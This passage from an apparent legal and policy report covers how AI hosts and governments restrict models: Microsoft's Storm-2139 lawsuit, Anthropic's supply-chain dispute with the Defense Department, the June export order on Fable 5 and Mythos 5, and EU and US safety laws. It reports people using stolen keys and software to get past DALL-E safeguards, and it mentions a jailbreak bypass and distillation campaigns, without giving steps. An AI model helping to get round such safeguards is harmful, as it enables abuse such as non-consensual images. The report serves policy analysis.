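Trespass to chattels is an old legal claim for interference with someone's belongings. California's highest court held in 2003 that it requires harm to the computer or to the owner's rights in it, so unwanted messages alone aren't enough. After Alsup rejected X's first attempt, X alleged that Bright Data's collection had caused server failures and slowed the site for users, and in November 2024 the court let that claim proceed. A host could try the same claim against a distillation campaign large enough to slow its service.

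None of these laws helps a host much against a customer who jailbreaks a model through their own account, though they are much more useful against someone who breaks into the host's systems.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, as Teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reported. Microsoft called the group Storm-2139 and accused it of profiting from access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. By February 2025 Microsoft had identified some of the defendants, and Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

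Microsoft alleges that the group used API keys stolen from customers to get into the service, and used software to get past the safeguards on DALL-E, an image generator. The defendants allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

Microsoft based its case on the CFAA, the DMCA, trademark law, a law against organised crime, trespass to chattels, and interference with contracts. It didn't sue for breach of contract, although it says the images violated its terms. The stolen keys make the CFAA claim far stronger than it would be against an ordinary jailbreaker, because the defendants had no permission to be on the system. Microsoft also sued three users for getting in with a stolen key, even though they apparently made nothing that broke its rules.

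Microsoft justified suing people on several continents in one American court by pointing to the companies those people depended on. The group's web addresses ended in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. The group had also routed images through an Amazon computer in the state. Goldsmith and Wu's point about the early internet also applies here, since Microsoft could reach the intermediaries more easily than the people using them.

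Microsoft asked for damages and for court orders to stop the scheme. An early order let it seize a website that the group relied on. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois, keeping the right to sue again, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. By December 2026 there was no widely reported final judgment, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would rule on the individual claims. Even with a judgment, collecting damages from someone in Iran would be very difficult. The practical benefits of the suit were probably that Microsoft seized the website and the group lost its anonymity.

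### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A host can usually impose its terms because a customer needs the model more than the host needs that customer. That wasn't true of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

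Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the rest of the sequence, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

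Either party could have ended the contract. The designation goes further by letting the Department stop its contractors from using Claude in their defence work. They may still use Claude for other customers. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), they don't have to remove Claude from that work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

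Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the results differed.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won, with a permanent injunction | The Department won, 2–1 |

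Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials had no "articulable basis" for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model.

The Washington case depended on the supplier's power over its model. The statute there covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Department considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds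 restrictions into Claude. The judges had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", but in their reading the law is concerned with what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons.

According to Mondaq, the majority found that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access or change the model after deployment. A trained refusal was therefore enough for the majority to reach its result, without relying on an army's obvious worry that a host could switch the model off. A customer without the weights usually can't remove a trained refusal.

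Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She didn't think the statute treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her distinction makes practical sense, since a customer can plan around a restriction it knows about but not around hidden sabotage. The Department can fairly answer that it has to trust the supplier to disclose everything. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 made that trust harder, although they came three months after the designation and had nothing to do with military customers.

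The majority also excused the Department for skipping the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires, because it thought they wouldn't have changed the decision. It rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same record. The appeals court said it didn't disagree with her ruling, since she was applying a narrower statute. But the difference in statutes doesn't fully explain why the two courts saw the government's motives so differently.

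On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic says a law aimed at hostile foreigners now presumptively covers every company that sells to the government. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That is hard to agree with, because so many suppliers write limits into their software.

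Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it decides, Lin's injunction blocks the designation under one statute while the Department keeps removing Claude under the other. If the September ruling stands, a supplier that openly refuses a military use risks losing its sales to other defence contractors as well as its own contract with the Department.

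## Government orders and statutes

The Defense Department could remove Claude from military work but couldn't stop others from using it. The Commerce Department could affect Anthropic's other customers too, and in June 2026 its letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers worldwide. Congress wrote the law behind that letter mainly for goods, software and documents that cross borders, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that never leaves its host's servers.

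### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter's main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

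A foreign person here means a company set up outside the United States, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered customers abroad, a Canadian student in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Checking account holders' passports wouldn't have told Anthropic the nationality of everyone using its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses build models into their own software. An American company's sales tool may send Fable 5 a request on behalf of an employee in Toronto, and Anthropic sees only the company's API key. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours.

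| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Members of the House of Representatives write to the department with questions about the order |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick ends the licence requirement for both models |
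| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if the government was mostly worried about who had access, because it could check a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure but not hundreds of millions of ordinary users. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter also indicated that Anthropic had addressed the risks behind the order.

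When the controls ended, Anthropic published four undertakings. It would:

1. give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside them;
2. tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them;
3. set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research;
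4. work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of what Anthropic promised continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Anthropic didn't name a penalty for breaking its promises, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had kept them. But the government could send another letter, which probably worries Anthropic more than a fine would.

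### How a letter can restrict one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls on civilian technology. It normally restricts items by publishing rules that describe them. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement starts immediately, without the public comment period of an ordinary rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls on a particular AI model.

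The rules also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. This is how the department could claim authority over foreigners inside the United States.

To justify the June order, the department had to establish three things:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items that the export rules cover.
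2. Giving someone the use of a model exports it or releases it to them.
3. The provisions cited in the letter allow a licence requirement this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies those provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, permits a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

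Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported hacking abilities give that fear some factual basis, but the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision against foreigners from every country. The department could reply that a Chinese officer can buy access through a reseller in any country, as the distillation campaigns showed. That argument would justify stricter identity checks in Britain more easily than a total ban on British customers.

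### Weights, outputs or access

The first two steps depend on what the government is controlling. Three days after the order, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, identified three possibilities.

| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, and foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
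| Dangerous outputs | Users who get help with controlled technology, such as hacking tools | The government has to identify the outputs and the technology |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Using a remote service may not be an export |

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the best fit for a control because they are the technology itself. A control on them would hardly affect customers, but it could stop foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some of the people needed to repair the model's safeguards, from working on the model.

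The argument about outputs relies on the legal definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If the rules control certain hacking software, a model's instructions for building it might count as technology. But the June letter named the models rather than a class of outputs, and Mayer Brown notes that it didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop. A control on outputs also wouldn't cover most of what Fable 5 produces, since a translated email or a corrected spreadsheet formula isn't needed to build anything on the control list.

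Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning it looks adequate before anyone examines the details. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions it cited. He also doubted that remote access to a model is an export. He is therefore closer to the order's critics than the word "plausible" suggests.

### The argument that access is not a release

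The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the second step. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology to a foreigner. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release if the person never learns anything about how it works. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, source code or design.

BIS had taken a similar position on cloud computing for years. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting anything, provided they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown counts three official opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website in June.

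The government's best reply is probably that access may give away the technology after all, if a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of such extraction is apparently not enough to make access a deemed export.

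The distillation argument also doesn't justify cutting off ordinary customers. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved more than 150 million exchanges, while a French accountant who asks ten questions a day would send only a few thousand a year. A quota and a ban on fake accounts would prevent most of the copying without cutting off customers like this.

Anthropic might have had another defence, because the export rules exempt software that its owner has made widely available, and hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. But this fits badly with the argument that letting someone use a model doesn't release it to them, since letting millions of people use it then doesn't seem to publish it either. A company challenging such an order would probably do better to rely on the argument about release.

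The essay also discusses sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. That law protects the free flow of "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify. Acting through the Treasury instead would therefore have given the government clearer power over services, but it would also have raised a new free-speech problem.

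Based on the published arguments, the government seems to have had clear power to apply the order to the weights, but its power to apply it to ordinary users seems doubtful. This is a serious defect, because almost everyone the order affected was an ordinary user.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated instead of testing the question in court. This was much safer, even if its legal position was right. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to \$1 million for each wilful violation, and a company that kept serving Fable 5 would have risked a violation with every foreign customer.

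A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. Its complaint, filed in Washington on 23 June, asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statute.

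The suit would have been difficult in any case, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion's argument about access did at least allege a fault of that kind.

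No judge ruled on the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion withdrew its claims by 7 July, after the government had rescinded the order. The legal question is as open as it was in June, and the next company to receive such a letter will have the same reasons to comply first.

### The control on weights that nobody enforced

The United States had tried a more conventional control eighteen months earlier, in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of advanced models to the export control list, as ECCN 4E091. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries.

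The entry covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters used for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, using 32 billion parameters for each. That comes to

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

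or about 3% of the threshold. The number is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is a poor measure of danger, though, since better methods get more ability out of each operation, and a distilled model benefits from computing that someone else paid for.

The rule exempted weights that their developer had published, however much computing went into training them. Reddie explains that nobody can contain weights after publication. The exemption was realistic, but it also let a company escape the control by publishing its weights, making them available to everyone, including the foreign governments the rule was supposed to keep them from.

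BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he relied on other provisions. It would have helped him little, because it covered copies of the weights and not the use of a hosted model.

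Since November, US export rules have had no general entry for model weights. A developer sending its weights to a data centre abroad has to consider who will receive them, what they will be used for, and whether BIS has sent it a letter.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question about access directly by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Under the bill, foreigners would need a BIS licence to use controlled items through a cloud service or similar network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

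The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It was also not among the three export-control bills that Eastland reported were going into the annual defence package in December. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used in June, since Congress wouldn't need to grant a power that BIS already had. That is weak evidence, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence, since WilmerHale notes that the agency had lobbied for the bill, apparently assuming it needed the legislation.

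In November BIS went ahead without it, with a new rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that sells a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule restricts the rental of chips, whichever model runs on them, and BIS links it to the export of the hardware. That gives it a firmer legal basis than the June order had, since a chip is plainly an item that someone ships. WilmerHale still doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule.

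The bill wouldn't have fully settled the Fable 5 case either, because it concerns remote access to items that are already controlled. The government would still have had to explain why a model is such an item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to publish the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then see in advance which models might need a licence.

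### Standing duties in Europe

An export order can stop a host from serving a model, but it doesn't require the host to secure the weights or fix a classifier. The European Union's AI Act requires both for the largest models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the old American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

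Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the serious risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The developer must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, though the Act doesn't define "adequate".

A code of practice from July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

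Signatories state which attackers their security for model weights should stop, which must include at least insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. This is close to RAND's SL3. Signatories also keep a record of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, limit who and what can access them, and check the backgrounds of people with access. If someone steals the weights, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the theft.

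The code requires safeguards that stay effective under jailbreaking and, where relevant, fine-tuning attacks. Its examples include filtering training data, checking requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users at first. A developer must also keep reviewing its risk assessment after release. This comes closer than any of the American laws to a duty to maintain a restriction, though the code sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak.

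The duty to protect weights doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights. Companies therefore don't have to guard a model when anyone can download it or a more capable one for free. The developer must still show that the risks are acceptable after publication, which could be hard for a very capable model whose refusals can be removed in ten minutes.

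The AI Office supervises these rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Standing duties in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised changes, reduces catastrophic risks, and decides whether those measures are good enough to deploy a model.

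The company chooses its own level of protection. It can comply by promising modest security and providing it, though customers and journalists can read the promise. It breaks the law if it ignores its framework or makes false statements about the risks. The state's Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to \$1 million per violation. No agency routinely inspects the servers, so enforcement depends a lot on employees, whom the law protects if they report certain dangers.

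SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intelligence service stole a leading model and used it quietly for a year, the developer might never have to report the theft to California.

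New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the Attorney General can seek up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

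President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown describes it as a mechanism for voluntary collaboration on the release of leading models. The order also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The order itself does not penalize companies that decline to cooperate.

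| Measure | Weights | Safeguards | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Adequate cybersecurity, with detailed measures in the code | Reduce systemic risks and keep reviewing them | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a security plan | Publish and follow a plan to reduce catastrophic risks | California's Attorney General | \$1 million per violation |
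| RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | New York's Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | \$1 million, then \$3 million |
| Order of 2 June | No binding duty | Voluntary cooperation before release | Federal agencies | None |

For a company with \$10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is \$300 million in Europe and \$1 million per violation in California. A \$1 million fine won't change what a developer spends on security, but the Californian law may still do some good by making companies write down a standard that their staff, investors and insurers can hold them to.

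Since June, developers' voluntary cooperation with the government has looked less voluntary. On the day of the partial release, another developer announced that, at officials' request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening. The order of 2 June has no penalty of its own, but the threat of an export letter serves as one, and companies cannot know in advance what would trigger such a letter.

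### Speed and a fair hearing

The best thing about the June order was its speed. If Fable 5 had really been giving users the abilities of Mythos 5, more attackers could have found flaws in banks and power grids each day it stayed online, and a three-month hearing would have been useless.

But a fast decision is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass and that the letter contained no details of the national security concern. According to Rozenshtein's summary, however, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. If so, Anthropic had some warning, though nothing close to a hearing.

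Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes reactions from people who thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again after the Defense Department dispute. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, couldn't tell whether he was seeing a campaign against one company or extreme caution about security. Others replied that Anthropic had advertised its model as dangerous and had little reason to complain when a government believed it. The public evidence doesn't settle the motive. A written explanation on 12 June would have let outsiders check whether the same reasoning applied to OpenAI's models, which remained on sale.

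The Defense Department case suggests that giving the host a hearing gets the government better information, as well as being fairer to the host. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Judge Lin found a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology in the Department's risk assessment, which the company could easily have corrected if asked.

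Speed and fairness are easier to combine than the June episode suggests. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the judge must give reasons, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar rule for AI models would have allowed the shutdown on 12 June and required the government to justify it by 26 June, the day it partly relented. The European rules partly combine speed and fairness. The Commission must normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before it restricts a model, except in urgent cases.

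Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a procedure if the government intends to switch leading models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar request in an essay days before the letter arrived. He supported a government power to block dangerous models and called for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute would also help the government, because an order that rests on doubtful authority works only while companies prefer negotiating to suing. A foreign-owned host with less to lose in Washington might sue.

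### Weights outside the country

An American order applies to weights on a server in Frankfurt if an American company controls them, because the company's location matters more than that of the chips. Anthropic and its three cloud partners switched off Fable 5 worldwide, including on any machines they used abroad, because all four have staff, assets and contracts in the United States.

Kimi K2 is different because its developer, Moonshot AI, is in China and its weights are on machines around the world. The US government could perhaps stop American clouds from hosting the model or ask NVIDIA to remove it from Hugging Face, but a company in Jakarta with a copy and eight chips could keep running it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the US government had claimed authority over some weights trained abroad on American chips. That claim ended with the rest of the control, and it would have been hard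 to enforce in Beijing.

The EU's law applies to any developer that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the Union, whom the Commission can contact. If the developer doesn't respond, the Commission can keep the model out of European products. This matters to a company that wants European customers, but very little to someone who has stolen the model's weights.

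A government can also try to control the chips that foreign hosts use. The November rule applies when one data centre, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in the restricted countries. A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit corresponds to

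$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

The limit on chips in a data centre is low enough to hinder the training of a leading model, but it still allows 94 servers with eight chips each, and one such server can run Kimi K2. A Chinese company that had stolen the weights of a similarly sized model could rent enough chips in a third country to run dozens of copies without the data centre reaching the limit.

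The threat of investigation or prison may deter a programmer from publishing software or a developer from releasing model weights, but it cannot retrieve copies that other people already have. Export controls on encryption are an early example. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case, while people in Europe kept using their copies.
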